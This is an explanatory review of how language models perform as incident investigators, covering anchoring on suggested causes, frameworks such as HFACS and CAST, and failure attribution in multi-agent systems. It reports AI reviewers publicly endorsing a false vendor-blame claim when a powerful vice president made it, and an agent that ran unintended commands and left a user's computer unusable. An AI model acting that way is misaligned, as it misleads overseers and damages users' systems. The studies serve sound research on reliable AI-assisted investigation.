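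Simpler methods can also produce rankings that depend on what investigators had already decided. *基于改进OATA的物体打击事故致因-责任人关联分析*, a Chinese study of accidents in which objects struck people, used algorithms that rank terms by frequency and context on the "Accident Causes" and "Liability Determination" sections of accident reports. The highest-ranked cause was "inadequate supervision", which is systemic. Because the algorithms only rank terms already in the reports, this emphasis must have come largely from the investigators who wrote them. A list of extracted causes should therefore not count as independent support for the reports behind it. The two studies used different reports and methods, so the contrast between their rankings doesn't prove that ChatGPT was harsher.

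To separate a model's own judgement from an inherited one, researchers need cases with a known cause and a verdict they can remove.

### An auditor that repeats what it reads

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain with six steps: raw material certification, manufacturing, quality inspection, shipping, receipt by a distributor, and receipt by a retailer. An AI agent handled each step and filed a report. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document. A separate model, the auditor, then had to name the step where the defect entered.

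An agent that noticed a problem reported the type of anomaly, its evidence in free text, and a "suspected origin", meaning the step it thought was responsible. The auditor read either these reports or the raw documents from the same episodes. All the agents used GPT-4.1 Mini in some runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in others. The main auditor was a different model, Qwen3-30B.

In 95% of episodes, the auditor reading the reports chose a step that some agent had suggested. This made it much less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. With GPT agents, no agent had suggested the true origin in 59.5% of episodes, and the auditor found it in only 4.1% of those. From the raw documents, the same auditor found it 60.3% of the time. A random guess among the five possible steps would have been right 20% of the time, and always naming the fifth step would have been right 31% of the time.

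When a document was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first step about 95% of the time, wherever the fault was. Arslan tested whether the agents were protecting their own companies and found that they were not.

Reports and raw documents differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered. Arslan therefore deleted the suspected-origin clause from the reports and changed nothing else. The table separates episodes where at least one agent had suggested the true step from those where none had.

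| Agents' model | Agents' suggestions | Auditor's accuracy with the clause | Accuracy without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Correct | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Correct | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

The reports still contained enough evidence to find many of the faults, but the auditor made little use of it when a suggestion was available. Deleting the clause closed only part of the gap, since 45.2% is well below the 60.3% from raw documents.

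Arslan also checked whether the free text revealed the answer. Excluding every episode in which the text named the true step or company made no difference for GPT agents. For Claude agents, this exclusion removed almost a third of the episodes and reduced the gain from 26.7 points to 20.1.

The deletion test was exploratory. Arslan had preregistered a different hypothesis, about shared responsibility in longer chains, and found no support for it. But a repeat of the deletion test, with both versions of the reports shuffled together, gave nearly the same results, so timing is unlikely to explain the effect. The larger doubt is whether the effect applies to real investigations. Many incident tickets have a field for the suspected cause, but Arslan's reports came from AI agents describing artificial defects.

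### When deleting a suggestion pays

Deleting suggestions helps when they are wrong and hurts when they are right, so the net effect depends on how often they are wrong. Arslan writes it as

Δ = P(wrong) × Δ_wrong + P(correct) × Δ_correct,

where Δ is the overall change in accuracy, P(wrong) is the share of episodes in which no agent suggested the true step, and the other two Δ terms are the changes in the table. If p stands for P(wrong), the result for GPT agents is

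Δ = 41.2p − 14.7(1 − p) = 55.9p − 14.7.

This is zero when p = 14.7/55.9, or about 0.26. On these figures, deletion helps on balance when more than about 26% of suggestions are wrong. For Claude agents, the threshold is almost the same, at 9.0/35.7, or about 25%.

The formula's prediction is close to the overall result. About 27% of the Claude agents' episodes had no correct suggestion, which is just above break-even, so the formula predicts a gain of about 0.7 points. Arslan reports a rise of 0.3 points, from 63.2% to 63.5%.

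The figures for GPT agents don't fit as well. With 59.5% of suggestions wrong, the formula predicts a gain of 18.6 points, but reported accuracy rose only 9.5 points, from 26.0% to 35.5%. The formula is a weighted average, so it has to hold if all the numbers describe the same episodes. The overall figures probably cover a different set, because combining the two GPT rows gives a starting accuracy of about 31%, not 26.0%. Deletion clearly helped in both calculations, but the size of the benefit is uncertain by a factor of two.

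The 26% threshold also doesn't carry over to other settings. Arslan repeated the test with a simulated software-delivery chain in which six vendors handled steps such as building, testing and security scanning. Deleting wrong suggestions raised accuracy by 47.7 points with GPT agents and 61.1 with Claude agents. Deleting correct ones didn't clearly lower accuracy, though the estimates were imprecise. If deleting correct suggestions does no harm, deletion would help at almost any error rate.

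The problem persisted with more capable auditors. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also scored 8.5 to 39.0 points higher without wrong suggestions. But on the GPT agents' reports, deleting correct suggestions lowered one auditor's score by 30.0 points and the other's by 17.5, so for at least one of them, deleting all suggestions would help overall only if more than 40% were wrong. GPT-5 also did poorly without suggestions. Where the GPT agents had been wrong, it found the true step in 28.1% of a sample of episodes after the deletion, compared with 45.2% for the much smaller Qwen model on the full set.

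An organisation could estimate its own P(wrong) by comparing the first suspected cause of each past incident with the cause it eventually established. It would also need to measure how much deletion helps and hurts its chosen model, and few organisations have enough incidents with firmly established causes to do that.

Giving the auditor the raw documents largely avoids the problem. With them, its overall accuracy was 63.9% for GPT agents and 63.3% for Claude agents, even though the two groups' suggestions differed greatly in quality. The auditor was more accurate with reports than with raw documents only when Claude agents had made a correct suggestion (80.6% versus 69.1%). Arslan recommends storing observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that the conclusions can be hidden from the auditor when necessary.

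False alarms also misled the auditor. It accused nobody in the 7,996 episodes with no defect and no alarm from any agent. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of episodes with GPT agents and 62.6% with Claude agents. An auditor that never starts an accusation can therefore look cautious in testing and still repeat most of the accusations it receives.

The request can also contain a verdict. In an earlier run, the auditor's instructions stated that someone had introduced a defect. In episodes with no defect, where every agent had been silent, the auditor still agreed that there was one 62.3% of the time with GPT agents and 83.3% with Claude agents. A neutral request also improved accuracy on real defects for GPT agents, from 26.0% to 38.2%. The wording of the request may help explain why three of the four models in the radiotherapy study supplied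 causes for a routine alert, since their prompt asked for a root cause analysis.

### When the verdict comes from a superior

In a company, suggestions about the cause often come from people with authority. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested how this affects models that review incidents. In their simulated company, an internal configuration change had caused an outage, but the person reporting it blamed an outside vendor. The researchers varied who that person was and ran each version 120 times across ten models.

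The reviewing models endorsed a false claim blaming the vendor in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern and in 20.0% when it came from a vice president with power over the reviewer. They settled on a wrong cause, whether the vendor or something else, in 37.5% of the runs with the vice president. Six of the ten models blamed the vendor at least once in those runs.

Ma and colleagues recorded each reviewer's private conclusion as well as its public one, to check whether reviewers had worked out the truth and then published what the vice president wanted. In a smaller test of 48 runs, they also separated the reporter's job title from the reporter's power over the reviewer.

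| Person blaming the vendor | Reviewer opened any evidence | Private conclusion wrong | Public conclusion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice president with power | 66.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Vice president without power | 75.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Engineer with power | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Engineer without power | 83.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Power over the reviewer raised the error rate by 25 points, while the grander title lowered it slightly. The reviewers' private conclusions were wrong as often as their public ones, which suggests that they were mostly mistaken rather than hiding what they knew. They also looked at less evidence when the reporter had power. Each row covers only 12 runs, and the effect of power in this smaller test could be chance (p = 0.07). The main comparison between the intern and the vice president is much stronger. The vice president's reviewers also opened fewer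 records and made more errors, both privately and publicly.

If models reach the wrong conclusion because they investigate less, telling them to be honest is unlikely to help much. Ma and colleagues instead added an independent check of the evidence before the reviewer could file the official report. In 20 new runs, no report falsely blamed the vendor. But they tried this fix with only one model, and four of the original ten had never made the error.

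In this experiment, the false claim shifted blame away from the company's own change. A manager who blames a junior engineer could plausibly lead a model to shift blame in the opposite direction, though the researchers didn't test that.

Removing every trace of authority from the record isn't a good solution either. If a manager ordered a rushed release, that order may be a systemic cause and has to stay. But the analyst model can start without the manager's later opinion about who was at fault.

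### Symptoms and coincidences

A record without verdicts can still mislead if it shows the symptom more clearly than the cause. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, ran six openly available models on 48,000 simulated cloud failures. The models received alerts and a description of how the system's parts were connected, and had to name the faulty part and the type of fault. At best, a model's top three diagnoses included the correct one in 36% of cases on the smaller of two systems and 9% on the larger.

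Besides blaming the component that showed the symptom, the models sometimes settled on one explanation early and neglected alternatives. Runs where they did this were correct at least 15 percentage points less often, although difficult cases might cause both the early fixation and the wrong answers.

Giving the models more data did not always improve their diagnoses. The alerts came from numerical measurements, text logs and records of calls between services. Removing the measurements or the logs made the diagnoses worse, but removing the call records often made them better, by up to 7 points for the full diagnosis. Riddell and colleagues observed that the call records were noisy and led the models to focus on which service had called which. The models then missed other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. This isn't a reason to discard call records, since they may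 contain the answer. But adding everything available to the prompt can make a rare and important signal harder to find.

The models in that study are weak by current standards, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what a leading model would achieve. Stronger models also confuse symptoms with causes in real operations. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 talk about keeping Anthropic's services running, Alex Palcuie described a recurring case. The company's servers cache intermediate results from prompts they have already processed. If they lose this cache, they have to process many prompts again, and the graphs show requests roughly doubling at the moment errors appear. Claude concluded every time that demand had grown and the company needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Adding the explanation to Claude's standing instructions helped with this pattern but not with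 other cases where Claude mistook correlation for cause.

Claude did much better during an incident on New Year's Eve, when a Claude service began returning errors. Palcuie had given Claude a description of how a request moves through the system, and Claude also had a guide to the company's data tables. It found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts. Those accounts belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 created recently, and Claude concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug.

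The data may partly explain the difference. Claude could keep querying until it found facts that distinguished fraud from an ordinary bug. But a graph of requests and errors fits both a rise in demand and a lost cache, and telling them apart requires another measurement, such as how often the servers were using the cache.

Timing is still a useful clue. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a case in which about 44 software tests had stopped running, and Claude linked the stoppage to a feature flag that had gone live that morning. But a model that treats timing as proof will tend to blame the operator, whose last action often comes just before the failure.

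### Assembling the record

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but most of its steps follow from the experiments above.

1. **Collect the original material.** This includes logs, change histories, messages and interview notes, with the time and source of each. Number the entries and require the model to cite them. When Ma and colleagues had a model audit workflows under a strict reporting format, 80 of its 81 findings had citations that led to real steps in the record. With a simple free-text request, only 42 of 87 did.

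2. **Add the conditions that logs omit.** Find out about staffing, working hours, deadlines, tool limits, reviews and earlier near misses. Include the documents that were available to the operator even if nobody opened them, so that the model can distinguish missing information from ignored information. Where a fact is unknown, write "unknown". In Oguz's fatigue scenarios, both models blamed the delivery company without knowing who had set the driver's hours.

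3. **Describe how the system normally works.** List the main rival explanations and look for data that would separate them. Label repeated alerts that come from the same fault, so that their number doesn't pass for extra evidence.

4. **Move verdicts to a separate file.** These include suspected-cause fields, findings of liability and opinions that people formed after the failure. Leave in any orders or pressure that came before it. Where a witness or an earlier report describes someone as "careless", put the observed action in the main record and keep the original wording in the separate file.

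5. **Write a neutral request.** Ask what happened and which factors contributed. Don't tell the model that someone made a mistake, and if it is unclear whether anything failed, allow it to answer that nothing did.

6. **Show the model the verdicts after its first draft.** Ask which numbered entries support or contradict each one. Arslan found that correct suggestions are valuable, so hiding them permanently has a cost. Whether a model can use them at this stage without simply adopting them is an open question, so keep the first draft for comparison.

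## Choosing a causal framework for the analysis

Even with a good record, the analyst model has to decide which facts count as causes, and the template it fills in partly determines its choice. A form with a single "root cause" field allows only one answer, which will often be the last action before the failure. A framework with levels also has sections for supervision and management, so the model has to write something about them, whether or not the record supports it.

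### A worked example

Suppose an ambulance service loses its dispatch system for 40 minutes early one Sunday. The incident is invented, and its record contains seven facts:

1. At 02:10 a technician installing a security update restarted the live server instead of the standby server.
2. The two servers' names differ by one character, and the tool does not ask for confirmation.
3. The technician was working alone, eleven hours into a shift.
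4. The procedure requires two people. The supervisor approved the work knowing that only one was available.
5. The second post had been vacant since the service froze hiring in the spring.
6. The health ministry had told every ambulance service to install the update by Monday.
7. The technician had muted the alarms, as the procedure for planned work requires, so nobody noticed the outage for 12 minutes.

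A model filling in a form with one "root cause" field would probably write that the technician restarted the wrong server, which is true but leaves out the other six facts.

An open question, such as "What happened, and which factors contributed?", lets a model mention all seven but doesn't require any of them. The model could list only the wrong restart, the similar names and the long shift. A reader couldn't tell whether it had ruled out the hiring freeze or overlooked it.

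HFACS and AcciMap sort the same facts into levels:

| Fact | HFACS level | AcciMap level |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong restart | Unsafe act | People involved |
| Similar names, no confirmation | Precondition | Equipment and surroundings |
| Alone, long shift | Precondition | People involved |
| Supervisor's approval | Unsafe supervision | Technical management |
| Alarms muted under the procedure | Organisational influence | Technical management |
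| Hiring freeze | Organisational influence | Company management |
| Ministry's deadline | None | Government |

HFACS has fixed categories, so the service could count how often understaffing appears across a hundred incidents. But the HFACS levels stop at the organisation, so it has no category for the ministry's deadline. Kroll and colleagues warn that a safety analysis is "only valid inside the frame it draws", and using HFACS here would exclude the deadline as a possible cause.

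AcciMap has a level for the deadline and requires arrows between causes. One chain runs from the hiring freeze to the vacant post to the technician working alone. Another might run from the deadline to the supervisor's approval, but nothing in the record shows that the deadline influenced the supervisor. Each arrow is a causal claim that needs its own evidence, so an investigator should ask the supervisor before drawing that one.

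Looking above the operator can also just shift the blame to another person. For example, a finding of "unsafe supervision" could lead to a reprimand for the supervisor. An analyst using CAST would ask what the supervisor knew and why approving the work seemed reasonable.

### How well models apply HFACS

Most tests of models with a causal framework use HFACS, because researchers can score its categories against experts' labels. The most useful score for operator-blame bias is recall on the organisational categories, which is the share of experts' organisational factors that the model also finds. If a model's recall is much lower on these categories than on unsafe acts, its analyses will lean towards blaming the operator.

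Two of the aviation studies leave out the organisational levels. The prompts in *Accident investigation via LLMs reasoning* (2025) guided GPT-4o through two stages to infer a pilot's unsafe acts and their preconditions from witness narratives. GPT-4o did better with these prompts than with four more general kinds, and it surpassed human experts on certain errors. But the prompts don't cover supervision or management.

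Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train a small open model on the same two levels. The share of accidents for which it gave exactly the right set of categories rose from 4% to 18%, and its score for partly correct answers reached 88%. The researchers left out the upper levels because small-aircraft accidents often involve private flights and rarely include organisational factors. That is reasonable for a private owner's plane, but the trained model has no category for organisational causes when a flight school or charter company contributed to the accident.

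The training reward is also a reason for caution. A partly correct answer earned a reward based on how many of the right categories it included. Adding a wrong category only forfeited the bonus for an exact match, as long as the category existed in HFACS. The reward therefore encouraged listing more categories when an exact match was uncertain.

iHuman Lab's *Human Factor Analysis of Helicopter Accidents using Large Language Models* (2024) compares six prompting methods on 215 fatal accidents in the United States. The best method had the model explore several lines of reasoning and backtrack from dead ends. It scored above 0.9 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision, the share of the model's findings that the experts shared. Scores were close to 0.99 for skill-based errors but weaker for communication failures and routine violations, which are habitual breaches of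 a rule. Both weak categories often point to systemic causes. If everyone breaks a rule, the rule or its enforcement is probably part of the problem. The lab's summary does not give recall for organisational categories.

In a study of drone incidents, seven models classified 200 reports, mostly written by the people flying the drones, into 18 categories across all four levels of HFACS. The models' F1 scores, averaged over the categories, ranged from 0.58 to 0.76. The table shows scores for four of the models, as simple averages over the categories in each level.

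| Model | Recall: unsafe acts | Recall: preconditions | Recall: supervision | Recall: organisation | Precision: organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 71% | 76% | 68% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 63% | 47% | 49% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87% | 88% | 80% | 86% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 70% | 42% | 38% | 74% |

Three of the four models missed organisational factors considerably more often than unsafe acts. GPT-4o found 95% of the problems with policies and procedures but only 27% of those with organisational culture and 32% of those with resources. In one report, a drone operator described a miscommunication with air traffic control. The experts attributed this to the operator's awareness and to team coordination, both preconditions, whereas GPT-4o called it a skill-based error by the operator.

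The gap isn't inevitable, since GPT-5-mini found organisational factors about as often as unsafe acts. However, 40% of its organisational findings, averaged over the categories, were absent from the experts' findings.

Under the same framework, one model also accused operators too often and another too rarely. The category "known deviation" means that the operator knowingly broke a rule. The published scores imply that GPT-4o-mini used it in 152 of the 200 reports, while the experts used it in 79. GPT-5 used it in 45 of the 197 reports it processed, while the experts used it in 77 of those.

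The experts made their labels by checking the output of another model, GPT-4.1-mini, so the labels are not fully independent of the models. The researchers also compared three models with human experts, but only on the two lower levels, where the humans did better on average. We don't know whether humans would also have done better on the organisational categories, which are harder to infer from a short report.

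In one experiment in the drone study, GPT-4o-mini's average F1 was 0.59 with only a basic prompt. Adding definitions of the categories raised it to 0.64, adding worked examples raised it to 0.65, and adding both raised it to 0.71. The gains were largest where the basic prompt did worst. F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.81 for ineffective supervision and from 0.42 to 0.70 for resource management, but only from 0.85 to 0.94 for decision errors by the operator, which the model already recognised well. Naming a framework in the prompt is therefore not enough, and the framework's upper levels need definitions and examples most.

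### Systems methods need more guidance

Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete. Leveson's alternatives, CAST and the related method STPA, are meant to cover more of those causes. They also require more judgment from the analyst than HFACS does, because the analyst has to decide what belongs in the system before looking for causes.

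In *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, Fowler, Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025) used ChatGPT 3.5 to apply CAST and AcciMap to the accident on British Airways flight 5390. One of the plane's cockpit windscreens blew out in flight in 1990 after maintenance staff had fitted it with the wrong bolts. ChatGPT's first CAST control map included only the maintenance technicians and their procedures. When the researchers asked it to add the airline's quality control and the aviation authority, it produced a map much closer to their own. ChatGPT left out air traffic control at first, then placed it under the authority of the flight crew.

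ChatGPT also listed 13 safety requirements, which the researchers accepted unchanged. The requirements cover manuals, checklists, training, audits and time pressure, but none concerns the regulator. The method was designed to cover every level of control, but the model started with the levels near the operator and considered higher ones only when someone told it to.

When ChatGPT used AcciMap, its written account was credible and mentioned economic policy and weak regulation. Its diagrams were inadequate even after feedback. Earlier work on CAST in the same conversation may have improved the written account. ChatGPT was also retelling a famous accident with a published official report, so the test provides little evidence of how it would investigate a new one.

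Two other methods usually look ahead to possible accidents, though investigators can adapt them:

- **STPA** (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) maps who or what controls each part of a system and asks which control actions could be unsafe.
- **FRAM** (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method) describes everyday work as a set of linked functions and asks how ordinary variations in them could combine to cause harm.

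Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out both methods without help. Both models failed to apply systems thinking or follow up on their own earlier answers, though ChatGPT was generally more thorough. This agrees with *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, 2023), which tested ChatGPT on STPA and found the results inadequate without human experts.

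*How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, by Sujan, Slater and Crumpton, describes in more detail how the models go wrong. They asked Google's Bard to analyse how a hospital arranges emergency CT scans. Bard listed reasonable functions but left out how the patient gets to the scanner. When it described what might vary, it concentrated on errors, misunderstandings and people not following instructions, whereas FRAM analysts usually look for trade-offs, such as a radiologist choosing between assessing new requests and finishing a backlog of reports. Bard's recommendations were mostly about protocols and making sure people follow them. ChatGPT made similarly traditional suggestions in a second test, on planes entering runways by mistake.

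The models therefore still returned to individual error while using the vocabulary of a systems method. Sujan and colleagues suggest that the much larger literature on traditional safety thinking may have biased the models, but they did not test this. Changing Bard's role helped somewhat. When the researchers told it to criticise its analysis as an experienced radiographer, it raised staff shortages and the messiness of real scheduling. When they told it to act as an independent safety expert, it recommended root cause analysis.

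GPT-3.5 and Bard are far behind current models. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 988 cases, some from safety investigations. The researchers removed the conclusions from expert documents and asked each model to propose explanations worth investigating. A judging model then compared the proposals with each other and with the explanations in the original documents. On the safety cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above the original documents and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked just below them. Current models may therefore need less help to look beyond the obvious explanation. But structured analytic techniques affected the models differently, so a framework that helps one model may not help another.

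### A change of framework in mental healthcare

England's National Health Service has been replacing root cause analysis with systems-based investigation. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports of each kind from one mental health trust. Each report was rated with the Learning Response Review and Improvement Tool, which has eight items scored 0 for little evidence, 1 for some and 2 for good.

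| What the tool looks for | Root cause reports | Systems-based reports | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involves the people affected, with compassion | 0.86 | 2.00 | < 0.001 |
| Uses a systems approach | 1.14 | 2.00 | < 0.001 |
| Treats human error as a symptom of a system problem | 0.86 | 1.43 | 0.17 |
| Avoids blame language | 0.86 | 1.57 | 0.10 |
| Considers why actions made sense at the time | 1.42 | 1.86 | 0.11 |
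| Avoids reasoning about what people should have done instead | 1.00 | 1.57 | 0.21 |
| Makes systems-focused, evidence-based recommendations | 1.00 | 1.86 | 0.03 |
| Is clear and easy to read | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |

The systems-based reports scored at least as well on every item. However, the differences on the four items closest to operator blame, from human error to reasoning about what people should have done, could be due to chance. With only seven reports in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

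The recommendations changed less than you would expect from the scores. Administrative measures, such as training and revised policies, made up 89% of the recommendations in the systems-based reports and 82% in the root cause reports. Recommendations about organisational factors became the most common kind, but many of them were to update a policy or procedure. The most common single recommendation under both frameworks was to remind staff of an existing policy or standard.

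Even the clear improvements are hard to attribute to the framework. The tool was designed for systems-based reports, so its scores partly reflect whether investigators followed the new instructions. The systems-based reports all concerned non-accidental deaths or homicides, while the older ones also covered incidents such as a medication error. The trust investigated fewer cases under the new policy and may have spent more time on each. Challinor and colleagues also found no formal evidence that the tool is valid or that different raters give similar scores, although their own two raters agreed well on the four reports they both checked.

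The tool is still a useful checklist for a model-written draft. A reviewer can score its items on blame language and on why actions made sense separately from the number of systemic causes, and so notice when a report covers every level but still blames the operator.

### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

A simpler template comes from Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, a study of failures in a personal-assistant system built from AI agents. Wu's protocol requires every postmortem to identify three layers of cause:

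- The **trigger** is the event that started the failure.
- The **amplifier** is the design flaw that spread it.
- The **concealer** is whatever was missing that would have let someone notice.

Claude helped write the 22 postmortems, so they are an example of a model using a causal framework in regular work.

In one incident, a malformed character in some collected text caused a request to fail. A logging function sent the error messages through the same channel as the data, and the next model in the chain treated them as content. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the system delivered this to the user as a routine digest. The malformed character was the trigger, and the shared channel was the amplifier. The failure stayed hidden because no check flagged it and the digest looked normal. Sending error messages to a separate channel was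 enough to prevent the error from spreading this way.

Wu calls a fix that addresses only the trigger "cosmetic", because there will always be another malformed character. Wu says every failure that recurred had received this kind of fix.

The template makes it difficult to end the analysis at the operator's mistake. In the ambulance example, the wrong restart is the trigger, the similar names and missing confirmation are the amplifier, and the muted alarms are the concealer. The technician's mistake stays in the analysis but falls in the layer Wu considers least worth repairing. However, the hiring freeze has no obvious place, because the amplifier is supposed to be a flaw in the system's design. A company that used only this template could therefore fix its software well without ever discussing staffing.

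Wu's study did not compare its template with another, and Wu and Claude both ran the system and classified its failures. The study covered only failures that had gone unnoticed for a time, so each was bound to have a concealer. A model told to name a concealer for an outage that everyone noticed at once might invent one.

### Boxes filled without evidence

Any template with required boxes has the same problem. A model may fill in a box for organisational causes just because it is there, and "inadequate training" or "poor safety culture" will sound plausible in almost any report.

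In the drone study, for example, GPT-5-mini reported a problem with the organisation's training programme in 154 of the 198 reports it processed, while experts found such a problem in 52. The model identified nearly all of those 52, but more than two thirds of its findings did not match the experts' labels. Someone who only counted systemic causes would have mistaken this over-reporting for an improvement.

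Many records also contain little information about managerial causes. For *ConstructCIE* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two experts labelled the causes in 530 narratives of construction accidents and marked the words that supported each label. They found behavioural factors in 41.5% of the narratives and managerial factors in only 6.4%. Management may have contributed to more of the accidents than this, because the narratives may not mention it. But a model that named a managerial cause for every accident would be guessing most of the time.

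The experts in the drone study, by contrast, found problems with policies or procedures in 155 of 200 reports. The two studies differ in their accidents and categories, and also in their standard of evidence, since the construction experts had to point to the text while the drone experts could infer a factor from the circumstances. An organisation should decide which standard it wants before it compares a model's findings with anyone else's.

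Removing the organisational box would avoid false findings, but it would bring back the original problem because nothing would prompt the model to consider causes above the operator. It is better to let the box stay empty and record the reason. One of Wu's incidents shows why the reason matters. A backup failed for 60 days while the diagnostic tools kept returning empty results. The investigation recorded these results as normal, but the operating system had denied the tools access.

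For each level of the framework, the request can therefore offer the model three possible answers:

1. A contributing factor, with the numbered entries in the record that support it.
2. No factor found, with the entries that the model checked.
3. Not enough evidence to tell, with the question someone would need to ask and the person who could answer it.

In the ambulance example, the hiring freeze would get the first answer, and the question of whether the deadline influenced the supervisor would get the third. No published study has tested this format. A model could still cite an entry that doesn't support its claim, so a person needs to check the citations.

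AcciMap is a sensible starting point for a single incident involving people and organisations, because its levels reach beyond the organisation and the model can write each link as a sentence instead of drawing a diagram. HFACS is more useful for comparing many incidents, provided someone first measures the chosen model's recall and precision at each level. CAST becomes more practical if an organisation already has an STPA, because investigators can reuse the STPA's map of who controls what, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out. If the model is given a map drawn by people who know the system, it also doesn't decide where the system ends, which is where ChatGPT first went wrong with flight 5390. AI agents have their own causal framework.

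## Investigating failures of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, browsing websites or buying things. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention one that had remote access to its user's computer. It changed the system in ways nobody intended and left the computer unusable. "The agent ran the wrong commands" would be a true explanation, but as incomplete as "the engineer mistyped". An investigator would also want to know:

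- how the developer trained the model, and whether the training rewarded finishing a task over stopping to ask
- what instructions the developer and the user gave it
- whether the software around the model passed on every error message
- which tools and permissions the agent had, and who granted them
- what other agents told it
- why the organisation deploying it let it act without approval

Operator and system are harder to separate when the operator is an AI agent than when it is a person. An agent is a designed product, so a flaw in its training is a systemic cause. "The model was at fault" can therefore be a finding about design, and retraining can change how every copy of the model behaves.

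An agent leaves a trace, the recorded sequence of its inputs, messages, tool calls and results, which can be far more complete than a person's memory of a shift. Investigators can sometimes replay the failed episode, rerunning it with one suspected cause changed.

Most research on agent failures asks a narrower question, which is what agent went wrong and at which step.

### Naming an agent and a step

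Many systems divide the work between several agents, such as a planner, a searcher and a checker. Failure attribution is the task of naming the agent and the step responsible for such a system's failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define it for runs in which one agent acts at each step. The failure step is the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, and the responsible agent is the one that acted there. In symbols, the failure step is

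t* = min{t ∈ {1, …, T} : Ω(H_t + C) = 0 for every feasible continuation C},

where T is the number of steps in the run, H_t is the trace up to and including step t, and Ω is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Suppose a travel company uses three agents to tell customers the price of a train ticket:

1. The planner asks the searcher for the price on the customer's date.
2. The searcher opens last year's price list by mistake and reports the wrong price.
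3. The checker, whose job is to compare the price with the current list, approves the answer without looking.

After step 2 the system could still have given the right answer, because the checker could have caught the mistake. After step 3 it could not, so t* is 3 and the responsible agent is the checker. Chen and colleagues intend this result. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, they consider the mistake recoverable until that agent misses it.

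Now suppose the company had saved last year's prices under this year's name, and the agents had no other source. The planner asks a sensible question, the searcher reads the correct file, and the checker approves the answer because it matches that file. The run was bound to fail before its first step, since no continuation could have produced the right price. But the steps are numbered from 1, so t* is 1 and, although the planner did nothing wrong, it is the responsible agent.

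This definition always identifies an agent. A failed run can't be rescued once it has ended, so the condition holds by the last step at the latest. There must therefore be a first step at which it holds, and some agent acted at that step.

Other definitions give different answers. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, uses a counterfactual definition, which *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states in full. A step is a "decisive error" if replacing the agent's action with a correct one and rerunning the system from there would have led to success. The responsible step is the earliest decisive error. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) allows several responsible steps because it includes every error that contributed to the failure and no agent later corrected.

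| Definition | The searcher opens the wrong list and the checker misses it | The company supplied only a mislabelled list |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest step at which failure was inevitable | Checker | Planner |
| Earliest step whose correction would have led to success | Searcher | Nobody |
| Every uncorrected error that contributed | Searcher, and probably the checker | Nobody |

In the mislabelled-list case, "nobody" is the better answer, but a benchmark that requires one agent and one step for every failure cannot record that answer.

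The word "feasible" is also ambiguous. Language models behave partly at random, so a searcher might guess the right price by luck. If lucky guesses count as feasible continuations, failure is rarely inevitable before the last step, and the definition will tend to pick out whichever agent acted last. In practice, annotators have to judge which continuations were realistic.

### Built-in blame or a debugging convention

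Failure attribution arguably has operator-blame bias built into it. The possible answers are agents and steps, so a systemic cause can't be the answer however strong the evidence for it. Some benchmarks also require the type of error, but the available types may still exclude systemic causes. The dataset card for Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, lists 17 types, such as hallucination, goal drift and inadequate verification. All 17 describe something an agent did, and none covers a broken tool, missing data or excessive permissions.

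The restriction can also distort statistics about where failures come from. Chen and colleagues found that agents that work with external systems, for example by browsing websites or editing code, accounted for roughly half of the failures in their benchmark. They suggest that these systems are often noisy and unpredictable. If so, some failures counted against a browsing agent may be partly due to the website.

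Failure attribution can be defended as a debugging convention that makes no claim about who deserves blame. Chen and colleagues describe it as work for developers, who need to know which component to repair. They apply the same definition to the planning and tool-use modules of a single agent, where the question of who deserves blame does not arise. A developer facing a trace of a hundred steps also saves a lot of time by knowing where to start reading. The definition can even direct attention towards safeguards, as in the first version of the ticket example, where it picks out the failed check instead of the searcher's more obvious mistake.

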